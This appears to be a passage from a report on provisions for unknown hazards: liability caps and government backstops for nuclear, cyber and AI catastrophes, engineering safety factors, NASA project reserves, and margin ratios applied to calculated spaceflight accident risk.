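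The American limit may still be far too small. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen. About 8 trillion of that was for dismantling the plant, a cost that liability cover would not pay. The remaining 13.5 trillion yen was worth nearly $120 billion, more than seven times the American limit.

Critics call this limit a subsidy, because operators do not pay for cover above it. Its value depends on the chance of a very large accident. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million per reactor per year, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. But shared liability also gives each operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

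### Proposals for cyber and AI

The American terrorism scheme can pay for a cyber-attack only if the attack meets the legal definition of terrorism. It must endanger people, property or infrastructure, cause damage in the United States and aim to coerce the public or influence the government. An attack by a criminal gang that only wants a ransom would probably not qualify, and a faulty software update certainly would not, though either could cause as much damage as a terrorist attack.

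In comments to the Treasury, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, proposes a separate backstop for cyber losses (FDD, 2026). It would keep the familiar structure of a trigger, a deductible, a shared layer, a cap on total liability and recoupment, but no one would have to prove a terrorist motive.

Allen is mainly concerned with the adoption of AI, but the researcher Cristian Trout made two proposals in 2024 that deal with AI catastrophes. One would follow the nuclear model, making developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for catastrophic events up to a limit and requiring them to insure that liability. The other would have the government cover losses that private insurers cannot bear and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. The government would survey experts to estimate that risk.

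The simplest argument for such schemes is that they make insurance easier to get. Insurers now exclude or tightly cap many AI losses, and a government that took on the largest ones could persuade them to cover the rest. The terrorism scheme supports this, since cover became widely available after 2002, although the law also required insurers to offer it.

A backstop could also give the government some influence over safety. The government could require developers to accept inspections before they received cover, or charge them less if they fixed known faults. This might not work, since FDD itself argues that cyber insurance is not improving customers' security. Risk-based fees for AI would also depend on probabilities that nobody can check against a record of catastrophes. The fees might still be useful for comparing developers, even if their general level was badly wrong.

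Opponents object that a backstop subsidises AI companies if the fee is too low, and that developers who expect taxpayers to pay may take less care. The second objection is strongest for losses a developer could pay itself. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm already escapes 90% of the cost through bankruptcy, so government cover above $100 billion would do little to weaken its incentive to take care, while cover that began at $1 billion could weaken it a great deal. The deductible should therefore be close to the most the developer can afford to pay.

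### Perils that no law names

Congress and Parliament created most of these schemes after a large loss had driven insurers away. Congress passed Price-Anderson before any such loss because reactor builders refused to proceed without it, and legislators already knew that they feared a nuclear accident. None of these laws covers a catastrophe outside its own subject, however large.

Losses from a listed peril can still go uninsured. Terrorists might cause the largest losses with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons, but most American commercial policies exclude such damage whatever its cause. The terrorism act reimburses insurers only for claims they have to pay, so a business with one of these exclusions would usually receive nothing for that damage.

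If no scheme covers a disaster, the government has to decide whom to help after it happens. Within weeks of the first lockdowns in 2020, Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent businesses about $800 billion and forgave most of it. No business had paid a premium for this help or taken any precaution to qualify for it.

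## Safety factors and project reserves in engineering

Engineers add strength to provide for unknown hazards, whereas insurers and governments set money aside. Managers of large projects also keep money, time and spare weight in reserve for unforeseen setbacks.

### Standard safety factors

Aircraft engineers call the largest load they expect in service the limit load. They multiply it by a safety factor to get the ultimate load, which the structure must survive. US federal regulations set the factor at 1.5 for both large helicopters (eCFR) and airliners (Code of Federal Regulations, *Factor of safety*). The airliner rule's wording dates from 1970, and the factor was still 1.5 in February 2026. According to SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load*, European rules also use 1.5, and a part must generally bear the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

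Other trades use different numbers, and building codes split the factor into several parts.

| Structure | Multiplier on the expected load | Treatment of material strength |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | 1.5 | Use a value that 99% of pieces exceed, or 90% if other parts can take over the load |
| Most metal structures on NASA spacecraft | 1.4 | Similar |
| European buildings | 1.35 for permanent loads, 1.5 for variable ones | Divide by 1.5 for concrete; usually no reduction for steel that yields |
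| American steel buildings | 1.2 for permanent loads, 1.6 for people and furniture | Count 90% of the strength at which steel yields |

The split reflects how well engineers know each quantity. They can predict a floor's own weight more easily than the weight of the people and furniture it will hold. If a European floor weighs 60 tonnes and may hold 40 tonnes of people and furniture, its designers plan for 1.35 × 60 + 1.5 × 40, or 141 tonnes, which is 1.41 times the expected load. Where concrete has to resist crushing, they also divide its strength by 1.5, which raises the overall factor to about 2.1.

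European code writers aim for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that an ordinary building's structure fails in 50 years. Their calculation covers variation in loads and materials, but not the mistakes by designers and builders that investigators blame for most real collapses. The aircraft safety factor of 1.5 has less theory behind it, since designers settled on it in the 1930s largely from experience.

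### One strut, worked through

Suppose a metal strut in a wing has a limit load of 100 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes.

1. The ultimate load is 1.5 × 100, or 150 kilonewtons.
2. The alloy breaks at 450 newtons per square millimetre, so the strut needs a cross-section of 150,000 ÷ 450, or 333 square millimetres.
3. The nearest standard bar measures 350 square millimetres and can carry 157.5 kilonewtons. The extra 5% is called the margin of safety.

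Without the safety factor, 222 square millimetres would be enough, so the factor makes the strut 50% heavier. A factor of 1.4 would require 311 square millimetres and save 7% of the weight, which is one reason spacecraft designers accept the lower factor.

The factor can absorb several errors at once. Suppose gusts load the strut 15% more than anyone expected, a simplified calculation misses another 10%, and a faulty batch of metal is 10% too weak. The strut then needs a factor of 1.15 × 1.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.41, so one sized for 1.5 holds. The engineer did not have to predict any of these errors, so the factor provides for unknown hazards, as long as they add load or reduce strength.

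A safety factor is only as reliable as the load estimate it is applied to. If the true load is twice the estimate, a strut with a factor of 1.5 breaks. For this reason the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires aircraft manufacturers to check their methods of predicting loads against measurements in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. Strength is easier to check than load. In 2006 Airbus bent a test wing of its A380 airliner until it broke, at about 1.45 times the limit load, and then reinforced the design.

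### Failures that extra strength does not prevent

The front edge of the space shuttle Columbia's wing had safety margins against every load its engineers expected. Massie and Morris, in *Risk Acceptance Personality Paradigm*, point out that the foam that struck it in 2003 imposed a load they had not expected. Later tests showed that the wing panels were far tougher than specified, but that foam could still make a 16-by-17-inch hole in them. More strength would have helped, but NASA's tools for predicting debris damage were too poor to show how much the wing needed.

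The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was not stiff enough. It opened in July 1940 and fell four months later in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady sideways push of much stronger winds. But the narrow, shallow deck began to twist, and the twisting drew more energy from the wind until the supports broke. A higher grade of steel would have made little difference, because stronger steel is no stiffer. The engineers who replaced the bridge used a wider deck with deep, open trusses, which resisted twisting and let air through. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but the profession had largely forgotten the hazard.

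The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had a cabin that could withstand more than twice its working pressure. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. Each flight had stretched the metal around openings in the cabin, and small cracks had grown until the skin tore. A safety factor compares one load with one strength, so it does not account for how often the load is applied. Thicker metal lowers the stress and so slows the cracks, but nobody can tell from a factor of 2 whether a cabin will last 1,000 flights or 100,000.

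De Havilland had tested a cabin section for fatigue, and it survived about 18,000 cycles. Engineers had first put the same section through much higher pressures to prove its strength. That treatment compressed the metal where cracks start and made it last longer than the metal in service, so the fatigue test overestimated how long the cabins would last.

### Redundancy and fail-safe design

An engineer can instead assume that a part has failed, for whatever reason, and check whether the rest would still work. A redundant system has other parts that can take over. A fail-safe structure keeps carrying its load after one part breaks, at least until someone finds the damage.

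This need not require more metal. The single strut in the example could carry 150 kilonewtons, but if it broke, nothing would be left to carry the load. Three struts side by side, each able to carry 50 kilonewtons, have the same total strength and, apart from the joints, the same weight. If one breaks, whether from fatigue, a bad weld or a bullet, the other two can still carry the limit load of 100 kilonewtons.

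Redundancy fails when a single cause disables every copy. If an aircraft has three hydraulic systems and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, all three fail together once in a billion flights. If just 1% of failures come from a cause that disables all three, they fail together about once in 100,000 flights. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems where their pipes ran close together. The crew steered with the remaining engines, but 112 of the 296 people on board died.

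A redundant part can also hide a fault. In 1977 a Boeing 707 cargo aircraft lost half its tailplane near Lusaka, Zambia. A fatigue crack had broken one member of a structure that its designers considered fail-safe. Nobody found the break, and the remaining members later failed too. Fail-safe design therefore depends on inspection, and inspectors have to know roughly where to look.

Other general protections work only in the setting their designers had in mind. NASA had prepared for a fire in flight, when the crew could let the cabin air out into space. But the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967, broke out during a ground test, when that was impossible. According to testimony that Massie and Morris reproduce, nobody in the test organisation or the programme office had considered the test hazardous, although the cabin was full of pure oxygen.

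### Contingency and management reserve

Project managers set aside one allowance, called contingency, for risks they have identified and another for problems nobody has listed. The usual way to calculate contingency, set out in *A model to develop and use risk contingency reserve*, is to multiply each risk's probability by its cost and add up the results, as insurers do in the scenario method. A 10% chance of a $50 million redesign therefore adds only $5 million to the contingency.

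Management reserve is for "unforeseen work that is within scope of the project", according to the Project Management Institute's definition, as quoted by MPUG, a training site for project managers. A sponsor who asks for an extra feature therefore has to pay for it separately. Infanti (2017) explains that the reserve should stay outside the baseline, the budget against which managers measure progress, because nobody can foresee the work it is for.

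Managers can't list unknown hazards and add up their costs, so they often set the reserve as a percentage of the project's total cost. In *Project Resources Control*, a set of NASA training slides, Maizel (2013) advises basing reserves on assessed risk rather than fixed rules. This makes sense for novelty and complexity, which a manager can judge without knowing what will go wrong. But the manager who assesses the risk usually wants the project approved and so has a reason to understate it, whereas a fixed percentage is harder to negotiate down.

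### A mass budget from concept to launch

Spacecraft engineers also ration weight, because a rocket can lift only so much. Their designs almost always get heavier as sketches turn into hardware with cables, brackets and fasteners. Engineers add a mass growth allowance to each estimate to cover this expected growth, and reduce the allowance as the design matures. Any capacity left over is the margin, which serves as a management reserve.

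Take a hypothetical spacecraft with a limit of 1,000 kilograms.

| Stage | Current estimate | Growth allowance | Predicted mass | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 680 kg | 25%, or 170 kg | 850 kg | 150 kg |
| Preliminary design | 740 kg | 15%, or 111 kg | 851 kg | 149 kg |
| Critical design review | 840 kg | 5%, or 42 kg | 882 kg | 118 kg |
| Weighed before launch | 890 kg | None | 890 kg | 110 kg |

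Between the concept and the preliminary design, the estimate grew by 60 kilograms and the allowance fell by 59. The predicted mass barely changed, so the allowance was about right. Tests then revealed an unexpected vibration, and the engineers added about 30 kilograms of stiffening. The allowance did not cover this addition, and the margin fell to 118 kilograms.

By launch the spacecraft weighed 31% more than first estimated. With only the 25% allowance, the limit would have been 850 kilograms, and the spacecraft would have been 32 kilograms over it at the critical design review, when much of the hardware was already on order. The engineers would then have had to remove an instrument, carry less fuel or find a bigger rocket. Maizel recommends having such cuts ready at several points in development. A planned cut works like a general response, because it frees mass or money whatever caused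 the shortage.

Massie and Morris note that programmes with tight limits on mass or cost may include margin only for known hazards and wait for unknown ones to emerge over time.

### NASA's 70% rule

NASA calculates its allowance for cost and time. Before it commits to building a project that will cost more than $250 million over its life, analysts simulate the work many times, varying the cost and length of each task and whether each listed risk occurs. The joint confidence level is the share of runs that meet both a given budget and a given completion date.

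NASA's *Funding Agency Baseline Commitment and Management Agreement Guidance* (2025) describes two budgets. The larger is the agency's commitment to Congress, normally set at 70% confidence. The project manager works to the smaller, normally set at no less than 50% confidence. Both include money not assigned to any task, which NASA calls unallocated future expenses.

Suppose the planned tasks cost $800 million, and the simulation gives $900 million at 50% confidence and $1 billion at 70%. The manager controls $900 million, of which $100 million is unallocated, and more senior officials hold another $100 million. A $150 million problem would use up the manager's reserve and half of the officials' reserve. If the whole $1 billion were development cost, NASA would have to report to Congress once it expected to spend $1.15 billion. It would need Congress to authorise the project again beyond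 $1.3 billion.

Meeting both budget and deadline is a stricter test than meeting either alone. If a project has an 80% chance of meeting its budget and an independent 80% chance of meeting its deadline, it has only a 64% chance of meeting both. In practice, delays cost money, so projects that miss one tend to miss the other, and the chance of meeting both is closer to 80%.

Even with a perfect simulation, budgeting at 70% confidence would leave about three projects in ten over budget, and the rule does not limit how far over they go. A bigger weakness is that the simulation covers only the tasks and risks analysts have entered. Unallocated future expenses are therefore closer to contingency than to management reserve, unless analysts widen their ranges to match the overruns of past projects, including those caused by surprises.

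### The record of space projects

Benjamin and colleagues report that NASA's most famous projects cost three to five times their first estimates, after adjusting for inflation to about 2015 dollars.

| Project | First estimate | Later cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | $53 billion (1962) | $160 billion (1969) | 3.0 |
| Space Shuttle | $46 billion (1970) | $210 billion (2011) | 4.6 |
| Hubble Space Telescope | $3.2 billion (1980) | $10.7 billion (2010) | 3.3 |
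| James Webb Space Telescope | $2.5 billion (1996) | $9.1 billion (2013) | 3.6 |

A 30% reserve on Apollo's first estimate would have been $16 billion, but the cost rose by $107 billion. The ratios are rough, however, because Benjamin and colleagues took all but the Webb figures from Wikipedia, and the Shuttle's total includes thirty years of flights. The ratios are also based on guesses that officials made before anyone had a detailed design, so they are better evidence about early optimism than about reserves.

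Chmielewski and Garner, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied 34 NASA missions and reported in 2009 that projects of every size tended to underestimate their costs, and that the accuracy of reserves had not improved in 20 years. Benjamin and colleagues, who cite the study, also list the causes that NASA's inspector general found in 2012: a culture of optimism, complex technology, unstable funding and a shortage of small projects on which managers could learn. None of these is an unknown hazard, but a reserve that has to make up for a low estimate has less left for real surprises.

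Overruns are smaller when measured from the baseline, which NASA sets near the end of preliminary design. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that most major projects completed since 2009 avoided significant overruns, but three of the 53 projects it analysed accounted for almost half of all overruns. A rule based on how often projects exceed their budgets gives little protection against a few very large overruns.

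The next year's assessment, GAO's *NASA* (2026), shows the same pattern. Three of 18 projects in development reported new overruns, totaling $501.4 million.

| Project | New overrun |
|---|---|
| Orion crew capsule | $261.0 million |
| Block 1B, an upgrade of the Space Launch System rocket | $229.4 million |
| NISAR, a radar satellite built with India | $11.0 million |

The 18 projects had together exceeded their baselines by nearly $4.7 billion. Orion accounted for about $3.5 billion of that, or about half its $6.8 billion baseline. It will leave the list in 2027 because it flew in April 2026, so the total will fall sharply even if no other project improves. GAO also had to use old estimates for several lunar projects whose plans NASA was changing. NASA had reported no overrun for one of these, a mobile launch tower, but GAO calculated that the contractor's costs could exceed the baseline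 by more than $100 million.

### How reserves go wrong

Managers can use up a reserve on ordinary problems before the surprises arrive. GAO describes project cost reserves as money for costs that projects expect to incur but have not yet assigned, so some of the reserve will go to expected costs. NASA's Block 1B rocket project used its schedule reserve to absorb late deliveries of major parts. When NASA dropped the rocket from its plans in February 2026, the project was still within its baseline schedule but had one month of reserve left. Reporting only whether the project was on schedule would not have shown how little reserve remained. Comparing the reserve with the remaining work is more useful. A reserve of $100 million against $400 million of remaining work is 25%. If the project then does half that work and spends $70 million of the reserve, the $30 million left is 15% of the remaining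 $200 million of work. That work includes final assembly and testing, when faults between subsystems tend to appear.

Funders also cut reserves, because money without a named purpose looks like waste. PMI's *Safety in numbers* quotes a practitioner who says sponsors want to remove contingencies, especially because these are poorly defined at the start. NASA's guidance gives officials three options when they cannot fund a project at the 70% confidence level. They can approve it at a lower level and record that they did so, approve it at 70% and ask for more money later, or rely on funds that other projects have not yet committed. NASA prefers to avoid the third option because several projects may count on the same money, and its finance office has to check that nobody has promised the same funds twice.

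In the guidance, Block 1B is an example of asking for more money later, and the Gateway lunar station, the crewed lunar lander and the mobile launch tower are examples of relying on other funds. By spring 2026 NASA had stopped or paused work on all of these except the lander, whose cost and schedule it was reviewing. GAO attributes this mainly to new mission plans and delays, so thin reserves may not have been the cause. Still, NASA's largest and most interdependent projects had the least secure allowances.

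Contract rules can hide reserves. According to guidance from the US Department of Energy (DOE), a contractor is not allowed to show management reserve as a separate budget in its price, so it has to include the reserve in the price and set it aside after the negotiation. Anyone judging the bid then cannot tell an allowance from a high estimate. Lloyd's found the same problem with cautious assumptions in insurers' reserves.

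Hidden reserves also protect a project less than a shared reserve of the same size. Suppose each of ten teams pads its estimate for a $10 million task by $2 million, and one team faces an unexpected $8 million cost. If the other nine have spent their padding, the project is $6 million short. A shared reserve of $20 million would have covered the cost and left $12 million.

People who know that a reserve is available may take less care to avoid needing it, as insured customers sometimes do. Keeping part of the reserve with senior officials limits this, because the project manager has to ask for it. Even so, projects seldom return reserve money. In September 2025, NASA launched IMAP, a probe that studies the edge of the solar system, three months ahead of its committed date and with $22.2 million of its development reserve unspent. The project moved all of that money into its operating budget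 and used a little over half of it for cost increases that managers had already identified.

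## Adding a margin to a calculated accident probability

Project reserves cover overruns in cost, time and weight. Researchers at NASA have proposed a similar allowance for the chance of losing a crew, which is the closest anyone comes in practice to quantifying unknown hazards. Benjamin and colleagues compared the accident risk that analysts could have calculated for past systems with the risk that became clear in hindsight. They use the ratio to set a margin for new systems.

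### How analysts calculate the risk

In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts start with an event that could begin an accident, such as a fuel leak, and trace what else would have to go wrong for the crew to die. They break each step down until they reach parts whose failure rates they know. Suppose fuel leaks on 1 flight in 100, the sensors miss 1 leak in 20, and 1 missed leak in 5 causes a fatal fire. The chance that the crew dies this way is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 10,000 per flight. Analysts repeat this for every sequence they can identify and combine the results.

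Analysts often give the accident probability as a range because they don't know the failure rates exactly. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, warn that this range can make decision-makers overconfident, because even a wide one reflects only uncertainty about the failures the analysts listed.

In 2009 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, recommended that NASA state how much risk it would accept. NASA agreed to set safety thresholds, which are the highest risk it will tolerate when a system first flies, and stricter safety goals for the long run. According to *Evolution of Risk Management at NASA* (Dezfuli, 2012), both refer to the actual risk, including hazards nobody has identified. A project therefore has to keep its calculated risk below the threshold or goal by some margin, and show that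 the margin is large enough to cover whatever the calculation missed. In its 2014 report the panel warned that early flights of the Orion capsule and its rocket could be significantly riskier than calculated.

### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

The Shuttle provides the most detailed evidence. In January 1986, on the 25th flight, hot gas leaked past an O-ring seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets and struck the external fuel tank, which ruptured. In 2003, on the 113th flight, foam from the fuel tank punctured the front edge of Columbia's wing, and hot gas entered the wing during re-entry. Each accident killed seven astronauts.

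Engineers had underestimated both hazards. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this largely to overconfidence after earlier successes and to poor checking of models such as the one for foam damage.

Estimates of the Shuttle's risk varied enormously.

| Date of estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | The same approach, with more use of failure data |
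| 1995 | 1 in 131 | Assessment of selected systems during ascent, entry and landing |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar to 1995, unpublished |
| 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 | Full assessments after Columbia |
| 2011, for the first flight in 1981 | 1 in 12 | Full assessment in hindsight |

The last figure comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin and colleagues, 2011), which used the Shuttle's latest risk model to recalculate the risk at earlier stages of the programme. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, but it later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, because more debris then hit the spacecraft. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

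Benjamin and colleagues then estimated how much of the early risk an analyst could have calculated at the time. One of them took the hindsight model and replaced its early probabilities for two scenarios, debris strikes during ascent and catastrophic booster failure. He used the probabilities that analysts gave these scenarios at the end of the programme, as if neither accident had happened. On this basis, the actual risk was about 5 times the calculable risk just before Challenger's last flight and about 3 times before the 87th flight.

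No analyst in 1986 had produced that calculable risk, so the factor of 5 depends on a reconstruction. The first-flight figure of 1 in 12 is about 3 times the actual estimate from 1983 and more than 800 times the lowest one from 1982. The reconstruction is a fairer test of a good assessment, but a project that uses a poor assessment could underestimate its risk by a much larger factor.

The flight record does little to confirm the factor. The chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss would have been about 1% whether the risk on every flight was 1 in 12 or a fifth of that, 1 in 60. The evidence that the early risk was as high as 1 in 12 therefore comes from the hindsight model and from what engineers learned about the seals and the foam.

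### Rockets and reactors

Benjamin and colleagues also examined 19 families of rockets that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them had flown at least five times by the end of 1999. Across the first five launches of each of these 15 families, 21 of 75 failed, or 28%. The failure rate over all launches of all 19 families was about 7%, a quarter as high.

That fourfold fall reflects both unknown hazards and engineers' fixes to weaknesses they already knew about. Benjamin and colleagues separated the two effects for three early rockets.

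| Rocket family | Early risk from all causes ÷ early risk from known causes | Early risk from known causes ÷ risk once mature | How it was developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz | 10 | 2.0 | By the Soviet Union under extreme time pressure |
| Atlas | 3 | 1.6 | By the United States under moderately strong time pressure |
| Delta | About 1 | 1.7 | From an earlier rocket, Thor, with its unreliable parts replaced |

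If known weaknesses account for a factor of 1.6 to 2 across all the rockets, hazards that engineers had missed or underestimated account for the remaining factor of about 2 to 2.5, which is well below the Shuttle's factor of 5.

The figures for single rockets are also uncertain. Engineers had made no probabilistic risk assessment for most of these programmes, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known risk from how failure rates fell over time. They measured early failure rates by counting how many launches it took to reach ten failures. Atlas took 19 launches, which gives a rate of 53%. Only six of the 19 families had failed ten times, so this method is biased towards unreliable rockets. Other researchers used different methods on the same data and got both higher and lower early rates.

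The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial nuclear reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate, so Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the study had understated the risk by a factor of between 4 and 10. The upper figure is probably too high, because stopping the count soon after an accident inflates the rate.

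If the prediction had been right, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents. This is reasonable evidence that the prediction was too low, but three accidents are too few to establish by how much. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 12 times the prediction. Also, the study described American plants, but two of the accidents happened in other countries, one of them in a very different type of reactor.

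Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk, so the accident rate from known risks is about one in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's prediction. In their view, the analysts estimated the known risks fairly well, and the rest of the gap came from risks the analysts left out.

Less direct evidence gives similar factors. Early failure rates were 12 times the mature rate for some hydro-mechanical equipment and 6 times for some US Army systems. Benjamin and colleagues assumed that better technology explained a factor of 2 in each case, which leaves factors of 6 and 3. They also cite a method for predicting human error in which a constant shortage of time makes errors five times as likely.

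### The margin ratios

The margin ratio is the missed risk divided by the calculated risk, so it is 1 less than the factors above. If the actual risk is 5 times the calculated risk, the margin ratio is 4.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest different ratios depending on how people design and manage the system. In their table, summarised here, "new" covers new technology, new combinations of old technology, designs scaled beyond what engineers understand, and tightly coupled parts, where a fault in one quickly affects others.

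| Margin ratio | Design | Time pressure | Priorities | Management | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same as or equivalent to one that has flown at least 125 times, with a risk that has levelled off | Any | Any | Any | Shuttle and three rocket families after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Familiar | Mild at most | Safety above cost and schedule | Inclusive | Delta |
| About 2 | New | At least moderate | Cost and schedule at least equal to safety | Tends to be hierarchical | Atlas |
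| About 2 | New | Significant | Safety above cost and schedule | Inclusive | Shuttle, if it had had the post-Columbia improvements |
| About 4 | New | Significant | Cost or schedule at least equal to safety | Tends to be hierarchical | Shuttle; less formally, reactors and human error |
| Up to 9 | New, and well beyond what engineers understand | Extreme | Cost or schedule well above safety | Highly hierarchical | Molniya and Soyuz |

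They include management because many accidents began when people failed to share information. For example, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one organisation used metric units and another used imperial ones. A calculation that covers only equipment failures would miss such a mistake, but an outsider can often see beforehand that several suppliers are working without enough oversight.

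The categories leave a lot to judgement. The first row at 2 differs from the row at 4 mainly in whether time pressure is "moderate" or "significant", yet this doubles the margin. Delta is the evidence for a ratio of 1, but its figures imply a ratio of about 0. For the second row at 2, Benjamin and colleagues estimated how the Shuttle would have done with its later improvements, rather than taking the number from a real system. In an earlier version from 2014, they justified the same number by imagining that managers had put safety first.

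### Applying the ratio

If a margin ratio is right, the total risk is the calculated risk multiplied by 1 plus the ratio. The highest calculated risk that a project can accept is therefore:

Limit on calculated risk = limit on total risk ÷ (1 + margin ratio)

Suppose NASA will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew of a new spacecraft. Its engineers are using new technology under significant time pressure and give the schedule the same priority as safety, so the ratio is 4. The calculated risk must then be no higher than 1 in 500. Known hazards account for 0.2%, and the margin covers the other 0.8%. With a ratio of 1 the limit would be 1 in 200, and with a ratio of 9 it would be 1 in 1,000.

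If the analysts calculate 1 in 300, the estimated total is 5 in 300, or 1 in 60, which is too high for the spacecraft to pass. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes two remedies. Engineers can redesign the spacecraft to reduce the known risk, or the project can reduce the likely unknown risk and so justify a smaller margin. If managers gave safety priority over schedule and made it easier for staff to raise concerns, the ratio of unknown to known risk might fall to 2. The total would then be 3 in 300, or 1 in 100, and the spacecraft would just pass.

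This gives managers a reason to run the project better. It also tempts them to describe it favourably, because claiming that management is inclusive is much easier than redesigning a spacecraft. Somebody outside the project should therefore choose the category.

Multiplying the known risk, instead of adding a fixed amount, also assumes that known and unknown risks rise and fall together. Benjamin and colleagues argue that they often do, because many fixes, such as photographing the Shuttle in orbit, protect against more than one hazard.

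But a narrow fix can make a project appear to pass while leaving the unknown risk unchanged. Suppose the calculated risk is 1 in 250, or 0.4%, and the unknown risk is actually four times as large, at 1.6%. Engineers then replace one faulty valve, which halves the calculated risk to 0.2%. The method now puts the unknown risk at 0.8% and the total at 1%, which meets the limit. The unknown risk is still 1.6%, so the true total is 1.8%, or about 1 in 56.

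### What the ratios leave out

Both Shuttle losses came from underappreciated hazards, so the Shuttle's ratio is weak evidence about causes that nobody had listed. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the lack of losses from unlisted causes to the Shuttle's fairly mature technology and to extensive testing, which they think had removed most unknown hazards before the first flight. A system with less testing or less familiar technology could have many more unknown hazards. The reactor accidents are better evidence about unlisted causes, but there are only two of them.

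Hindsight estimates are also incomplete, because a model can include only hazards that somebody has noticed. A flaw with a 1 in 500 chance of destroying the Shuttle on any flight would have had about a 76% chance of causing no losses in all 135 flights. Unless a near miss or an inspection revealed the flaw, the hindsight estimate would omit it too. The true ratio for the Shuttle could therefore be higher than 4, even if the reconstruction of the known risk was right.

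Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that most of their data come from spaceflight, and most rows of their table are based on a single rocket or spacecraft. They present the ratios as typical values and recommend using better data where available. Applying the ratios to another industry, or to AI, assumes that analysts there miss about as much as rocket engineers did.

The ratios also apply only to a full assessment whose results are consistent with experience of similar systems, and from which analysts have not knowingly left out important sources of risk. Otherwise, leaving out hazards would reduce the margin as well as the calculated risk. The lowest estimate for the Shuttle in 1982 was 1 in 10,000. A margin ratio of 4 would have raised it to 1 in 2,000, still less than a hundredth of the hindsight figure.

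Despite these problems, using no margin is hard to defend. That means using a ratio of 0, which Benjamin and colleagues reserve for systems that have flown at least 125 times. Even 125 flights may be too few after a major change. Columbia was lost on the shuttle program's 113th flight, about 20 flights after the change to the foam process had increased the risk.

### NASA's current guidance

NASA's current risk management handbook, published in November 2024, keeps the method. In it, Dezfuli and colleagues tell analysts to estimate the unknown and underappreciated risk by comparing the record of similar activities with the risk calculated from known scenarios. The comparison relies on leading indicators, which are warning signs such as complexity, novelty and schedule pressure. Analysts have to consider every indicator they can identify for the most important activities, but can consider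 fewer for less important ones.

The handbook also applies the method to cost. In its example, analysts calculate a programme cost of $2 billion from known risks, but programmes with similar complexity, novelty and time pressure have cost $3 billion, so the margin is $1 billion. Signs that a project is already in trouble, such as missed milestones or a shrinking reserve, belong in the calculation of known risk, not in the margin.

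The handbook's safety example is harder to reconcile with the earlier table, from 2016. It describes a new system under significant time pressure, with inclusive management and safety given priority over schedule, and multiplies a calculated risk of 1 in 100 by 5 to get 1 in 20. The table gives such a system a margin ratio of about 2, which would mean multiplying by 3 to get about 1 in 33. The example may be only an illustration, but an analyst who copied it would add twice the margin in the table.

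### Putting unknown causes into the model

Everett and Dezfuli propose including unknown causes in the risk model. Analysts often draw the ways a system can fail as a fault tree, in which an "OR" gate means that any one of several causes is enough to produce the failure. Everett and Dezfuli add a branch labelled "unknown causes" to the gate. Engineers call this an undeveloped event because nobody breaks it down further. Analysts can add such a branch for the whole spacecraft and for each subsystem.

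The branch has no parts with known failure rates, so its probability has to come from a separate judgement about the total risk. If known and unknown causes are independent, then:

P(unknown) = (P(total) − P(known)) ÷ (1 − P(known))

If known causes have a 10% chance of destroying a rocket and experts put the total chance at 30%, unknown causes have a 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 22%, chance of destroying it. In a simulation that allowed for uncertainty in both inputs, Everett and Dezfuli got an average of 23%.

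Experts can draw on experience with similar systems to estimate the total risk. Launch vehicles have rarely done better than one failure in 200 launches, so a claim of 1 in 5,000 for a new rocket is doubtful. Everett and Dezfuli then revise the experts' estimate using the calculated risk and an estimate of how much of the total risk the calculation captures. If analysts usually find about 30% of the total risk, a calculated risk of 10% suggests a total of about 33%.

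This completeness figure contains much the same information as a margin ratio. If an analysis finds 20% of the risk, it has missed four times as much as it found, so the margin ratio is 4. The new method therefore still needs a record of how much past analyses missed.

The model's main advantage is that it can show where unknown hazards are most likely to be. Suppose a rocket has a new engine and an old fuel tank, each with a calculated risk of 0.2%. Applying one margin ratio to the whole rocket would give both parts the same total risk. If analysts think they have found 20% of the engine's risk and 80% of the tank's, the total risks are 1% for the engine and 0.25% for the tank, so they should test the engine first. The model can also account for successful flights, which make a large unknown risk less likely but barely change a standard assessment.

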